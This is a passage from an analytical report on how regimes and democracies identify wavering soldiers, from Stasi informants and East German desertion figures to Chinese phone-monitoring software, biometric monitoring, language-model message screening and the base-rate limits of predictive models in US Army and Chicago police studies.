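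A loyal comrade who heard a proposal to desert also had a reason to report it. In 1961 the authorities arrested 27 members of the armed forces and police for assisting desertions or failing to report them. The threat of arrest made ordinary soldiers into occasional informants, even if they had never agreed to work for the Stasi.

Officers reinforced the pair system by breaking up groups of friends. Until February 1987 they replaced about a third of each border company every six months, and after that the changes came every four months. They could also use the duty roster to isolate a soldier with a bad attitude or wear him down with constant shifts. Officers could do all this without knowing who was about to desert. A soldier might be willing to desert if one other man did, but the pair system kept him from learning that such a man existed. Informants added to this effect by discouraging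 talk of desertion.

Informants did not prevent every escape. In their report for 1986, MfS (1987), the Stasi's investigators recorded 14 soldiers who had escaped to West Germany or West Berlin, all of them from the border troops. Ten fled alone and four in pairs. Six of the 14 first shot, disarmed, knocked down or locked up their post leader or fellow guard.

The pair system made desertion rarer but made some desertions violent, since a man who could not trust his partner had to get past him. *Was steht in den Akten?* (Zwie-Gespräch, 1993) reports from the military archive that 25 East German soldiers were shot dead at the border. Deserting soldiers killed 11 of them, and two others were deserters shot as they fled. One of the two researchers behind the paper had been a deputy head of the border troops, which may have affected his choice of subject, but the figures do not reflect well on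 the system he had helped to run.

The strain also showed among men who did not desert. The border troops recorded 22 suicide attempts from December 1987 to November 1988, eight of them fatal. In nine cases the motives were directly related to border service, according to APuZ, but it is impossible to say how much informants contributed compared with isolation, long shifts and the order to shoot.

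### How many border guards deserted?

It is often repeated that 7,000 East German border guards tried to desert, of whom 2,500 succeeded and 5,500 failed. These figures cannot all be right, because 2,500 and 5,500 add up to 8,000. The Stasi's own reports are a better guide for the years they cover. Successful desertions were hard to hide, since the men turned up in the West. The number of prevented desertions is less certain because it depended on what the Stasi regarded as an attempt.

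According to a January 1962 report in the Stasi-Mediathek, 293 members of the border command deserted in 1961, out of 380 deserters from the army as a whole. Of these border troops, 135 left before the Berlin Wall went up on 13 August and 158 in the remaining months, so the rate rose from about four a week to almost eight. The Stasi blamed Western efforts to entice guards away and a hurried intake of young volunteers whom it had not had time to vet fully. Fifty of the 158 had joined since the beginning of August. The Wall may also have prompted desertions by making many guards realise at the same time that their chance to leave might not last.

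Surveillance caught few would-be deserters in time. In 1961, the authorities arrested 34 members of the border command for planning to desert, about one for every nine who got away. Across the armed forces and police, arrests equaled 17 percent of successful desertions.

By the 1970s there were far fewer. The MfS investigators' report for 1976 and the MfS report for 1978 each include the previous year's figures:

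| Year | All forces: escaped | All forces: prevented | Border troops: escaped | Border troops: prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 16 | 49 | 10 | not legible |
| 1976 | 6 | 47 | 5 | 8 |
| 1977 | 11 | 57 | 10 | 10 |
| 1978 | 9 | 38 | 8 | 6 |

The state was much less effective at preventing desertion among border troops than in its other forces. From 1976 to 1978, it prevented 142 desertions, while 26 succeeded. Among border troops, 23 men escaped and 24 failed, compared with three who escaped and 118 who failed in the other forces. Informants were at least as common in border companies as in the rest of the army, so weaker surveillance can hardly explain the difference. A soldier at an inland base had to travel to the border before crossing it, which gave the authorities several chances to catch him. A border guard was already there, armed, and knew the fences. Civilians had much worse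 odds than border guards. The border troops themselves estimated that the state stopped at least 95 percent of all escape attempts in the 1970s and 1980s.

A desertion could also be called "prevented" when no informant had given a warning. MfS (1980), a report by the investigators, describes 12 would-be deserters who had already left their bases. The authorities caught one near the border, three in searches inside the country, and three in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. The other five failed in their attempt or gave themselves up. Surveillance in the barracks had failed to stop these men, who were stopped instead by searches or by the border itself.

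Desertions fell from 293 in 1961 to ten or fewer a year in the late 1970s, but over the same period East Germany built metal fences and vehicle ditches, laid mines, and installed devices that fired steel splinters at anyone who touched the fence. It also introduced conscription, which allowed it to choose border guards with few or no relatives in the West. Informants probably contributed, especially by making it dangerous to look for an accomplice, but these figures can't be used to separate their effect from that of the fences and the choice of recruits. After the state removed the mines and splinter devices in the mid-1980s, successful desertions from all forces rose from nine in 1985 to 14 in 1986, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

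The later reports suggest that informants in the border companies rarely provided the evidence for an arrest. According to MfS (1989), investigators opened cases in 1988 against 30 servicemen and others in uniform whom they suspected of planning to desert to the West, and only one belonged to the border troops. The Stasi may already have moved the doubtful men away from the border, in which case a low number of arrests would be a sign of success. But in MfS (1988) the investigators concluded that most men who had deserted or tried to had political and personal problems that nobody had recognised before or during their service. The investigators had the benefit of hindsight, and anyone looking for causes in a deserter's past will usually find some. Even so, they were admitting that the vetting, the officers' assessments and the informants had missed most of these men.

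Soldiers who would try to desert would have been difficult to find. From 1976 to 1978 there were about 16 attempts a year among some 50,000 border troops, so an average company of 90 would have seen one about every 35 years. If seven men were under watch at a time and each served 18 months, the company's informants would have watched around 160 soldiers in those 35 years. The companies at the fence probably had more attempts than this average implies, and some men may have stayed because they knew about the informants. Even so, nearly all the soldiers the Stasi watched in these companies would never have tried to desert.

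Some deserters may not have known long beforehand that they would desert. The investigators found that three men had acted on the spur of the moment, some of them after drinking. Their earlier report, MfS (1981), traced most decisions to desert to dislike of military service and attraction to life in the West, but found that impersonal treatment by superiors was among the final triggers. Informants could report a soldier's opinions and his relatives in the West months in advance, but they could not foresee a later quarrel with a superior.

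## Software that reads soldiers' phones, messages and bodies

A soldier's phone holds a written record of much of what he says out of an informant's hearing, as well as where he goes and what he pays for. The best-known attempt to use this record comes from China, where the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, reported in 2018 on monitoring software for soldiers' phones. The software's maker said it was running on more than 500,000 devices in over 100 military institutions. By this account, the software analysed messages and social circles and could classify a soldier as high-risk and in need of political education.

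The supplier made these claims about its own product, and no outside body has publicly confirmed them. If they were right and each soldier had one phone, the software covered about a quarter of China's roughly two million active personnel, though the total may have included phones that soldiers had since replaced. But a soldier told the same newspaper about punishments for using a second, unmonitored phone, which make sense only if some units required the software.

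### What a phone supplies

According to Gong, in *China's army relaxes rules on smartphone and internet usage*, new rules that took effect in May 2018 let Chinese soldiers use mobile phones in their personal time without asking a superior. In return, each soldier had to register his name, position and phone model, along with his WeChat account and QQ number (WeChat and QQ are the main Chinese messaging services). A security office with this register can link an online account to a particular soldier and his unit without touching his phone.

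Software on the phone can collect far more. In 2017 the Rocket Force, which controls China's missiles, was testing a program that the army could install remotely and described as a "safe space for soldiers to surf the internet". It tracked the phone's location, looked for sensitive words and alerted the authorities if a soldier tried to leak classified data, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese military developing software to tip off authorities*.

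A former software engineer, Liu Dadong, has described a more intrusive program from the same year. He worked at a small Beijing firm that was bidding for a navy contract, and left China in 2019. Chinascope's *Ex-Engineer Details Chinese Navy's Soldier Monitoring App* summarises his account. The program recorded which apps a soldier used, his browsing, calls, photos and location, and everything he typed, and sent it all to a central server in real time. The engineers also tested a "geofence", which raised an alert if a phone moved more than a set distance, such as 100 metres, from where it was supposed to be.

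Liu is the only witness, and he told his story to the Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese Communist Party. But the program he described had a word list, location tracking and automatic alerts, like the Rocket Force program that the army willingly publicised. None of this was technically difficult in 2017. He probably did work on such a program, but a bid doesn't show that the navy bought it or put it on sailors' phones.

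Different types of data could reveal different things about defection. Typed text may contain opinions or, occasionally, a plan. Location data can show that a man has left his post, though often too late to stop him, or that soldiers from several units keep meeting at the same flat. Call records reveal friendships even if no one monitors what is said. Payment records can reveal gambling debts, which might lead a man to desert or sell secrets whatever he thinks of the government.

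Armies also hold years of records on postings, training, discipline and family, often in separate databases. *Research on big data technology for military human resources combining knowledge graph* (Feng, Wang and Wang, 2025) proposes joining such records using a knowledge graph and a language model. The graph stores facts as links, for example between a man, his unit and his former commander, and the language model lets officials query it in ordinary language. The proposal is for general personnel management, but the same links would help anyone searching for a suspect's associates.

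### How the data become a category

The simplest programs follow rules, sending an alert when a message contains a word on the list or a phone crosses the geofence. Liu said that the navy program's list of sensitive terms was regularly updated from official sources. Such rules are easy to write and to explain to a commander, but they ignore what a message means. A soldier who copies out his notes from a lecture against "colour revolutions" may trigger more alerts than one who tells his brother that he won't be there on Saturday.

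A program has to combine many signs to place someone in a high-risk group. The maker of the 2018 software did not publish its method, but a hypothetical points system shows how one could work. A sensitive word might add three points, a call to a dismissed soldier two, and an hour on a forbidden website one, with the program flagging anyone who reaches ten points in a month. A soldier who used a sensitive word in each of four tasteless jokes that month would be flagged with twelve points, while one who had privately decided not to fire on demonstrators would get none. Whoever sets the points decides what counts as disloyalty. If a more sophisticated program learns its own weights from past cases, its scores will reflect what earlier officers chose to punish.

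Social circles are hard to use as a warning sign because many soldiers will have had contact with a flagged man. In a company of 100, suppose that each man exchanges messages with ten others chosen at random, and that the program has flagged four men. About 34 of the other 96 would have exchanged messages with at least one of the four. The program would have to separate close friendships from routine messages about the duty roster, perhaps by looking at the time of day and the number of replies.

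Such a map could still help a regime stop a cascade of defections, because defection can spread through friendships. An informant in one barracks room can see only a few of these friendships, while phones record nearly all of them. But phones do not record a soldier's threshold, meaning how many others would have to desert before he did, because hardly anyone writes that to a friend.

### Who sees the result, and what follows

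Public accounts are vaguer about who receives the information. Liu described a central server, and the Rocket Force program alerted unnamed "authorities". In the Chinese army, the political officer would be a natural recipient. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, describes his influence over personnel as significant, so he could act on an alert. An alert about the commander or the political officer himself would have to go to someone above them, which raises the question of who controls the system.

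Political education, the consequence that the software's maker described, is mild. A regime can mistakenly send many soldiers to extra lectures with far less harm to itself than if it mistakenly arrested them. Punishments for evading supervision can be harsher. Kristin Huang, in the South China Morning Post, described how a soldier surnamed Chen bought a second-hand phone without permission. He used it to discuss military secrets with friends and family and to send them photographs, and he revealed while playing games that he was a soldier. The army made him write a confession and criticise himself in front of other soldiers, and it discharged him. A brigade then used his case as a lesson for its troops.

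Chen's offence was carelessness with secrets, and nothing suggests he was disloyal. Soldiers hide phones for many reasons, including games, girlfriends and gambling, so a hidden phone is poor evidence that its owner intends to defect. A hidden phone also makes the official one less informative, because a soldier who keeps his private life on the second phone and reads party news on the first will look better than an honest soldier with only one.

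Taiwan has the same problem, although it is a democracy and its aim is to protect secrets. Since 2016 its soldiers have had to install a control program on any smartphone they bring into a base. According to KOC, a Taiwanese company, the program blocks the camera, location services, Bluetooth and wireless hotspots. It also logs attempts to use them, locks the phone and notifies the unit. Soldiers respond by carrying an "A phone" for inspection and a "B phone" for use. The defence ministry counted 477 smartphone violations in 2021, and KOC thinks these were a small fraction of the total because most units had no equipment for finding hidden phones. The program did not stop one army lieutenant colonel from photographing material from a major exercise with his B phone and mailing the phone to mainland China, though customs officers intercepted it.

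### What the Chinese army has asked for since

The most detailed later evidence comes from the Chinese army's requests for bids. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most have nothing to do with loyalty, but a few describe tools that could be used to watch soldiers.

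One request was for a tool to carry out "deep inspection" of phones. It would recover deleted information and retrieve cloud data from apps the owner had uninstalled, so a soldier's attempt to clean his phone the night before an inspection would only partly work. It would also analyse WeChat and Alipay payments for signs of gambling and use AI to recognise "illegal" images. The tool seems meant for periodic inspections, in which an official takes the phone and connects it to a machine, rather than for constant monitoring.

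Another request was for an AI tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people. It would scan their posts and videos on WeChat Moments, Douyin and Weibo in real time, and use phone numbers and registration traces to find out who was gambling, gaming or using a VPN, a service that gets around China's internet controls. The 2018 registration rule would make such searches much easier, since the army already has its soldiers' account names.

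Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the targets of these tools were military personnel, civilians or others. They think the army may be watching its own soldiers to guard against insider threats. The emphasis on gambling and VPNs suggests a search for ordinary misconduct more than for political opponents, though a soldier who uses a VPN may well be reading forbidden news. The requests describe what the army wanted, which may differ from what it received. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which is typical of experiments.

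The army's requests for cameras are less ambiguous. It wanted facial recognition at base gates, and some requests included gait analysis, which identifies people by how they walk. In one request, it asked for enough storage for five million faces. These systems mainly keep intruders out, but they would also record when each soldier comes and goes, even if he leaves his phone in his locker.

No known Chinese military tender or article from 2025 or 2026 describes a working loyalty score, under the label "smart political work" or any other. Bao, Zhang and Yan (2025) do describe a civilian platform, at a power company in Zhejiang province, that is meant to give early warning of problems in employees' "ideological dynamics". The Taipei Times (2026) reported in June on leaked documents about an app for Chinese public employees, who earn points for reposting official content and writing comments.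 The app ranks individuals on a leaderboard and displays each office's completion rates.

A points app of this kind measures obedience. It rewards what Kuran calls preference falsification, because a man who despises the party can repost its slogans as quickly as one who admires it. Officials would learn who is lazy or openly unwilling, and perhaps who has stopped pretending. An army could easily adopt a similar app, but the leaked documents do not show that one has.

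The Chinese Communist Party still does much of its loyalty work in person. *What goes on inside the 10-week ideology camp* (Zhang, 2026) reports that hundreds of senior Chinese officers attended a ten-week course that Xi Jinping had personally decided to launch. Taking so many officers away from their duties for that long suggests that the leadership does not think software can replace such work, although a leadership with a reliable electronic measure of loyalty might still hold these courses because they teach as well as test.

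### Bracelets, faces and brain waves

The Chinese army openly monitors soldiers' psychological state. Defense One's *China Gears Up for Cognitive Warfare* (2023) cites reports in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, that a growing number of units were giving each soldier a sensor bracelet. The bracelets are part of an "Intelligent Psychological Monitoring System", which also records soldiers' faces continuously, assesses their state of mind in real time and stores the results. If the readings look worrying, the system sends for a counsellor. The system appears to be in use in some units, but the evidence comes from the army itself and includes no measure of how well the system works.

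Other units rely on older methods. One special warfare brigade keeps a file on every member's psychological state and behaviour, according to South China Morning Post's *Mental health*, and the 71st Group Army assigned a counsellor to each battalion during stress training. Even an army that doesn't doubt its soldiers' loyalty has good reasons to do this, because frightened and exhausted soldiers fight badly and sometimes kill themselves.

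Chinese military medical journals have also published research on detecting stress and mental disorders. For *Analysis of serum microRNA expression profile in military personnel* (2026), published in the armed police's journal, Chen, Li and colleagues tested 100 young soldiers and officers before and after a demanding task. They then compared blood samples from eight people who showed psychological stress and eight who did not, looking for molecules that might serve as markers. In 2025, the same journal published a review of AI that recognises depression from facial expressions. *Neural networks in mental disorder identification and intervention* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a wider review in the Naval Medical University's journal, covers programs that use speech, faces, bodily signals and social media posts. It describes them as promising for early screening but warns that they are hard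 to interpret and may not work on new groups of people. None of this medical research claims to measure loyalty.

Chinese researchers have proposed "emotion recognition and behavior tracking for soldiers" through sensors built into their equipment, according to AFCEA, an American association for military communications. The researchers considered civilian devices useless for highly trained troops. Their stated concern was performance in combat.

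Stress readings could still be relevant to defection. If a riot police company hears at noon that it may have to shoot that evening, the pulses of 30 of its 100 men might rise sharply. Some of the 30 may be thinking of refusing, but others may intend to obey and feel sick about it, or may be afraid of the crowd. A man who decided long ago to refuse may be quite calm. A bracelet measures arousal but not its cause, so a ruler might gain more from comparing whole companies and keeping the most agitated one away from the crowd.

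An institute in Hefei made the boldest claim to infer people's thoughts from bodily signals. On 1 July 2022, the anniversary of the Communist Party's founding, it posted a video about software that it said could gauge party members' response to political education. *China Boasts of 'Mind-reading' Artificial Intelligence that Supports 'AI-tocracy'* (Joyce Huang, 2022) describes a man scrolling through party material at a kiosk while the software monitored how attentive he was. Press reports at the time said the system combined facial expressions with brain waves and the skin's electrical response, which changes as a person sweats. The institute said the software would strengthen members' determination to "listen to the party and follow the party".

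The video caused an outcry on the Chinese internet, and the institute soon removed it. The institute did not answer calls and emails from Voice of America. No one outside the institute has published a test of the software, and it is not known whether the institute used it beyond a demonstration. The software was meant for party members, and no evidence connects it with soldiers.

Even if the software worked as the video showed, it would have measured attention rather than loyalty. A bored party member may be loyal, and a dissident may study a speech by Xi closely in order to argue with it. To infer loyalty from attention, the institute would have needed a group of people whose real loyalty it already knew, but people in China have strong reasons to hide disloyalty from a state laboratory. Joyce Huang notes that a party school in Sichuan had developed a similar system, "Smart Red Cloud", as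 early as 2017. A Chinese newspaper said it could "calculate" members' loyalty from their reactions to political education. If either system had proved accurate, the party would probably have kept quiet about it and used it on generals, so the silence since 2022 is weak evidence either way.

### Insider-threat monitoring in democracies

Democracies also watch their soldiers with software, using some of the same techniques. The US defence department's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called ADAMS (Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales) after an army psychiatrist killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Its researchers looked for people whose behaviour on work computers had changed, or differed from that of colleagues in similar jobs. A clerk who suddenly copies thousands of files at night would stand out in both ways. ADAMS was a research programme, but American agencies now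 have to monitor activity on their classified networks, a requirement introduced after a large leak of military and diplomatic documents in 2010.

The US government also routinely uses continuous vetting for people with security clearances. It used to reinvestigate them every five or ten years, but now it checks criminal, financial and other records automatically and sends an alert when something new appears, such as an arrest or a large debt. An investigator verifies the alert, and the person may lose the clearance but can contest the decision.

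The stated purpose of these systems is to prevent espionage, leaks and violence. American clearance rules include allegiance to the United States as a criterion, but they define a lack of it mainly by acts such as sabotage, terrorism or support for overthrowing the government by force. Disliking the president is not supposed to count. A system for detecting defection has to look beyond such acts, because a soldier who would refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd may have committed no offence and may regard himself as a patriot.

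The difference also affects which data the state may take. An American intelligence brigade told its soldiers to download an app to their own phones, but a commander could not inspect the phones to check, Britzky reported in *PSA* (2019). American wearable programmes mostly concern health. In 2020 the defence department helped equip some 8,500 soldiers with a watch and a ring that tracked 165 biological markers, according to Defense One. In a later Army programme, commanders from company level up receive aggregated data on their units' readiness, according to USAMRDC, the Army's medical research command. *Uncle Sam Wants Your Phone?* (2018), from the Center for Digital Ethics & Policy, discusses DARPA-funded research on using a phone's motion sensor, camera and microphone to look for early signs of illness or injury.

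These limits are legal, not technical. A program that detects changes in a man's habits will do so whether he is about to leak documents, leave his wife or join a protest. A government that wanted to use American-style monitoring against political opponents in the ranks would have to change the rules and the list of warning signs, but it could keep most of the equipment.

Less is publicly known about Russia and Iran, where rulers have more obvious reasons to fear that their forces will waver. *Something to Remember Us By*, a report by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, analysed the phone of a man whom the Russian authorities had detained and then released. Spyware on the returned phone could track his location, record calls and keystrokes, and read encrypted messages. He said that officers had beaten him and tried hard to recruit him as an informant for the FSB, the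 domestic security service. There is no sign that he was a soldier. If his account is right, the FSB wanted an informant as well as the contents of his phone, presumably because he could go to meetings and ask questions. An army would not need to arrest its soldiers to install such spyware, since it can order them to hand over their phones.

Iran has no well-documented equivalent of the Chinese phone software. It may not use any, or it may keep it secret. Either way, a security service can learn a good deal from telephone companies without installing anything.

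### What language models add

The programs of 2017 and 2018 could collect far more text than anyone could read, so they relied heavily on lists of forbidden words. Language models can interpret a message using the messages before it. "What an honour to stand in the sun again" contains no forbidden word, but a model given the rest of the conversation can usually recognise it as a complaint. It can also tell when a soldier who mentions a mutiny is describing a film. Slang, private nicknames and minority languages hinder language models less than they hindered word lists, although soldiers can still defeat the models by agreeing on a code in person.

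Reading soldiers' messages with a language model costs little. If 500,000 soldiers each send 50 messages a day, they send 25 million in all. A person who spends five seconds on each message can read 5,760 in an eight-hour day, so the army would need about 4,300 people reading every day, and they would lack context. A language model could process each message together with 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) of earlier conversation and information about the sender. At ten cents per million tokens, this would cost $2,500 a day, or less than two dollars per soldier per year. The Stasi needed thousands of informants and officers to watch fewer soldiers, and it learned only what the informants happened to hear and chose to pass on.

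A model also avoids some weaknesses of the Stasi's conscript informants, who reported mostly from memory and soon finished their service. It can get a soldier's exact words from his phone within seconds. But the Stasi watched pubs as well as barracks, and a program that reads texts misses what soldiers say when they go drinking without their phones. An informant can also draw a man out by pretending to share his doubts. A chatbot that offers soldiers confidential counselling could do something similar, but no army is known to have used one for this purpose.

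A ruler may gain most from using this software to judge whole units. A political officer who reports poor morale harms his own record, as the Soviet zampolit did. A model could summarise every evening what the men of each company are saying about their officers, their pay and the demonstrators, without relying on anybody in the unit. If an order to disperse a crowd were about to turn many of the men against him at once, the ruler might see the mood change in time to send a different company, without needing to know which men would have refused. But this works only while soldiers write what they think, and they have reason to write less once they know that a program can recognise sarcasm.

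The Chinese army has the means to build such a system. *China's Military AI Wish List* already includes the tool for screening thousands of people's posts. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that the military had sought tools based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in dozens of procurement documents over six months in 2025. DeepSeek's models are free to download and can run on Chinese chips, so an army could process soldiers' messages on its own computers without sending them to a company. The security firm Recorded Future (2025) concluded that the army had probably bought generative AI for intelligence work, where the aim is to process more material faster and at lower cost.

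Police researchers have described uses closer to reading soldiers' messages, though their plans are for watching civilians. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reports that they were studying models that process social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records together, including in the city of Yueqing. According to the Jamestown Foundation, most police applications of DeepSeek were still pilots by late 2025, and officers mainly used it to draft documents. No public evidence shows that any army has a language model reading all its soldiers' messages for signs of disloyalty, though an army that did would have good reason to hide it.

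Even if software could read soldiers' messages at little cost, investigating the suspicious ones would still take a lot of work. If a model flagged one message in 10,000, the army in the example would have 2,500 flagged messages to deal with every day. The Stasi's military department handled fewer than 400 formal cases in all of 1988. A second model could sort the flags and discard the weakest, but someone would still have to talk to the soldier, question his friends and decide whether he could be trusted with a rifle.

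## How well wavering individuals can be identified

Political officers, informants and phone-monitoring programs can all miss a wavering soldier or flag a loyal one. A method's sensitivity is the share of wavering people it flags, and its specificity is the share of loyal people it doesn't flag. A ruler with a list of flagged names mainly wants to know how many of those people are really wavering, which also depends on the base rate, the share of the whole force that is wavering.

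Suppose that 1 percent of a force of 300,000 is wavering, and that a test flags 80 percent of waverers and 5 percent of loyal men. It flags 2,400 of the 3,000 waverers and 14,850 of the 297,000 loyal men, so only about 14 percent of the flagged men are wavering. If only 0.1 percent of the force is wavering, the same test flags 240 waverers and 14,985 loyal men, and the share of flagged men who are wavering falls below 2 percent.

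Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives a formula for how good a test must be. He derived it for American courts, which use risk scores when deciding whom to detain before trial, but it applies to any test. The likelihood ratio, LR, is the sensitivity divided by the share of loyal people wrongly flagged, so it is 80/5 = 16 in the example. For a share *α* of the flags to be correct at a base rate *π*, the test needs

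LR ≥ *α*/(1 − *α*) × (1 − *π*)/*π*

If 1 percent of soldiers and police are wavering, a test must flag waverers at 99 times the rate it flags others for half of its flags to be correct. The required ratio rises to 999 if only 0.1 percent are wavering. Pollanen estimates that the courts' tools achieve ratios between 2 and 6.

### Better tests and second checks

If the test caught every waverer but its specificity stayed the same, the share of correct flags would rise only from 14 to 17 percent. Raising specificity from 95 to 99 percent instead would bring that share to 45 percent, because most of the errors come from loyal men, who far outnumber waverers.

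The easiest way to raise specificity is to require more evidence before flagging anyone. But *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that a stricter threshold eventually loses true cases as well as false ones, so the list of flagged men improves more slowly than one might expect. Pollanen proves that adjusting the scores to give more realistic probabilities doesn't help either, because it leaves the men ranked in the same order.

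A second check can clear most of the loyal men who were wrongly flagged. If investigators examined all 17,250 flagged men with a separate test of the same quality, they would flag 1,920 waverers and about 740 loyal men again, so 72 percent of the remaining suspects would be wavering. However, the two tests together would miss 1,080 of the 3,000 waverers. At one day per man and 220 working days a year, the second check would occupy 78 investigators for a year.

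This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. But an investigator may read the same file that led to the flag, and a loyal man who has relatives abroad and grumbles a lot may fail both tests. If the second test wrongly confirmed 40 percent of the loyal suspects instead of 5 percent, only 24 percent of the people on the final list would be wavering.

Watching soldiers more closely can even make the list of suspects less reliable. Pollanen shows that this can happen when a program scores people by counting marks on their records, if extra surveillance adds more marks to innocent people's records than to guilty people's. Suppose a program looks for ten kinds of mark and flags anyone with four or more. If a loyal man in a lightly watched unit has a 10 percent chance of each mark, the program flags about 1 percent of the loyal men there. In a closely watched unit where the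 chance is 20 percent, it flags about 12 percent. So if a regime watches its riot police most closely because their loyalty matters most, its list could be least reliable for them.

### Predicting suicide and violence in the US Army

No public study measures how well anyone can predict political defection. The nearest evidence concerns other rare acts by soldiers and police. Much of it comes from Army STARRS, an American project begun in 2009 to study suicide among soldiers. Its researchers combined more than 50 administrative data systems with the records of everyone on active duty from 2004 to 2019.

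Rosellini, Monahan and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting non-familial major physical violent crime perpetration in the US Army*, used such records to predict murder, robbery and other serious violence. Of 975,057 soldiers who served between 2004 and 2009, 5,771 (about 0.6 percent) committed a first such crime. The important predictors included earlier crime, social disadvantage, an early career stage and treatment for mental disorders. The 5 percent of soldiers with the highest predicted risk committed about a third of the crimes, but by a rough calculation only about 4 percent of these high-risk soldiers committed such a crime.

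The model's AUC was 0.80 to 0.82. AUC is a common measure of the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen offender above a randomly chosen non-offender, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC and the 4 percent figure describe the same model, though an AUC of 0.8 sounds much more impressive. When the researchers tested the model on soldiers from 2011 to 2013, the AUC fell slightly, to 0.77, and the 5 percent of soldiers ranked highest accounted for half of the crimes, so the model evidently worked on new people a few years later.

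*Predicting suicide attempts among US Army soldiers* (Naifeh, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) examined more than a million annual health assessments from 452,473 soldiers. The assessments ask about suicidal thoughts, but soldiers who had denied having any made 95 percent of the suicide attempts in the next six months. A model based on medical and personnel records did far better, with 69.5 percent of attempts coming from the quarter of soldiers it ranked at highest risk (AUC 0.794).

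In these assessments, 99.8 percent of soldiers denied having suicidal thoughts (Mason, 2025, *USU Study Leverages Machine Learning to Improve Suicide Risk Detection in Soldiers*). An admission was still informative. If the remaining 0.2 percent accounted for 5 percent of the suicide attempts, their risk was about 25 times the average. Soldiers are less likely to report such thoughts when the Army may see their answers, according to Naifeh, quoted in the Military Health System's *Suicide prevention initiative SAFEGUARD intends to ‘connect warfighters with skills and support’* (2026). Soldiers have even more reason to hide plans to defect.

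Mason reports that adding aptitude-test scores and information about the places soldiers came from did not significantly improve the predictions. A security service that already has a soldier's main records may also gain little from collecting everything else about him, unless the new data are very different, such as his private messages.

*A Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Soldiers in the U.S. Army*, a successor study by Paine, Maggio and colleagues, extended the forecast to two years and covered 668,684 soldiers. The 10 percent of assessments with the highest predicted risk accounted for 46.5 percent of suicide attempts. Suicide deaths were harder to predict, with the top 5 percent accounting for less than a fifth of them. The correlation between a soldier's predicted risk of an attempt and his predicted risk of death was only 0.29. If suicide attempts and suicides need different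 models, a model that predicts desertion may be poor at predicting who will refuse to fire.

Identifying individuals is easier within a group in which the outcome is less rare. *The Army Study to Assess Risk and Resilience in Servicemembers (Army STARRS)*, an overview of the project, gives the yearly suicide rate as 18.5 per 100,000 across the U.S. Army and 263.9 per 100,000 in the year after soldiers leave a psychiatric hospital. After the 5 percent of hospital stays that a predictive model rated riskiest, the rate was 3,824 per 100,000. These stays preceded more than half of the suicides in the year after discharge, but at that rate fewer than 4 percent of the soldiers would die by suicide in a year. A regime could begin with soldiers who had already disobeyed an order, but it would overlook everyone who had not.

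The Army now uses these models to choose soldiers for trials of preventive programmes. *SAFEGUARD* (Nassif, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that gives high-risk soldiers five online group sessions on coping skills, presented as training in mental toughness. A soldier who would never have attempted suicide loses a few hours and may learn something useful. The Army can therefore make good use of a model whose flags are mostly wrong, but arresting everyone on such a list would be disastrous.

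### Predicting police misconduct in Chicago

In *Predicting Police Misconduct*, Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) studied the Chicago police, a force that was monitoring its own members for misconduct. They used records of 12,000 to 13,000 officers a year from 2010 to 2018, including complaints, use of force, attendance and arrests, to build a model that predicted misconduct over the following two years. They tested the model only on officers whose records they had not used to build it.

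During those two years, investigators upheld complaints of on-duty misconduct against 1.9 percent of officers. Among the 1 percent whom the model ranked riskiest, about 120 officers, the figure was 12.3 percent. For off-duty misconduct, such as domestic violence, the figures were 5 percent for the whole force and 29.9 percent for the top 1 percent. The model did much better than chance, but most of the officers it ranked riskiest had no recorded misconduct of the kind it was predicting.

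It also missed most of the officers who committed misconduct. The 5 percent of officers it rated riskiest, about 600 people, included only 22 percent of those with on-duty misconduct and 19 percent of those with off-duty misconduct. If defection follows the same pattern, most defectors will come from the large majority who were each rated a lower risk.

Some of the apparent false positives may have been officers who escaped punishment, since investigators upheld only 3.1 percent of on-duty complaints. Stoddard and colleagues worried that a model might partly learn which officers had the influence to avoid being found guilty. They could test this because investigations improved around 2017. Officers flagged only by a model trained on the newer data later had upheld complaints at a rate of 22.1 percent, compared with 6 percent for those flagged only by a model trained on the older data. The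 older model was still useful, but poor investigations had made it miss some of the riskiest officers. A regime that has protected well-connected officers would have the same problem with its loyalty files.

### Insider-threat detection and language models

Programs that look for employees stealing data or sabotaging systems report much higher accuracy. *Insight-LLM* (2025) reports that its system, which uses a language model, detected 96.8 percent of threats in one test and wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of normal cases, and that 96 percent of its flags were correct. But these figures imply that more than half of the test cases were threats. In a force where 1 percent of men were wavering, only 17 percent of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

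*An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, on a more realistic mix of four threats among 385 log entries, or about 1 percent. Both models found all four threats, but Sonnet also flagged about a tenth of the normal entries, so only about 9 percent of its flags were correct. Both models are now well behind the best available, and a newer one would probably raise fewer false alarms.

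Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, tested ten language models on the simulated records of a company with three wrongdoers. Models that were equally accurate in their final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how often they flagged normal activity. The weaker models also wrongly implicated an employee whose account an attacker had taken over. One rule for reducing false alarms forwarded a case only when two signals agreed, so it could not catch a careless employee who left only one kind of trace. A similar rule would miss a soldier who seemed loyal apart from one remark to a friend.

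Most of this research uses simulated data, because companies rarely publish records of real betrayals. According to Flynt, existing detectors scored 0.99 on CERT, the standard simulated dataset, but 0.83 on a newer one, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. On CERT, *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) identified 81 percent of the insiders, and 58 percent of the people it flagged were insiders. Another method in the same test produced almost no false alarms but identified almost none of the insiders.

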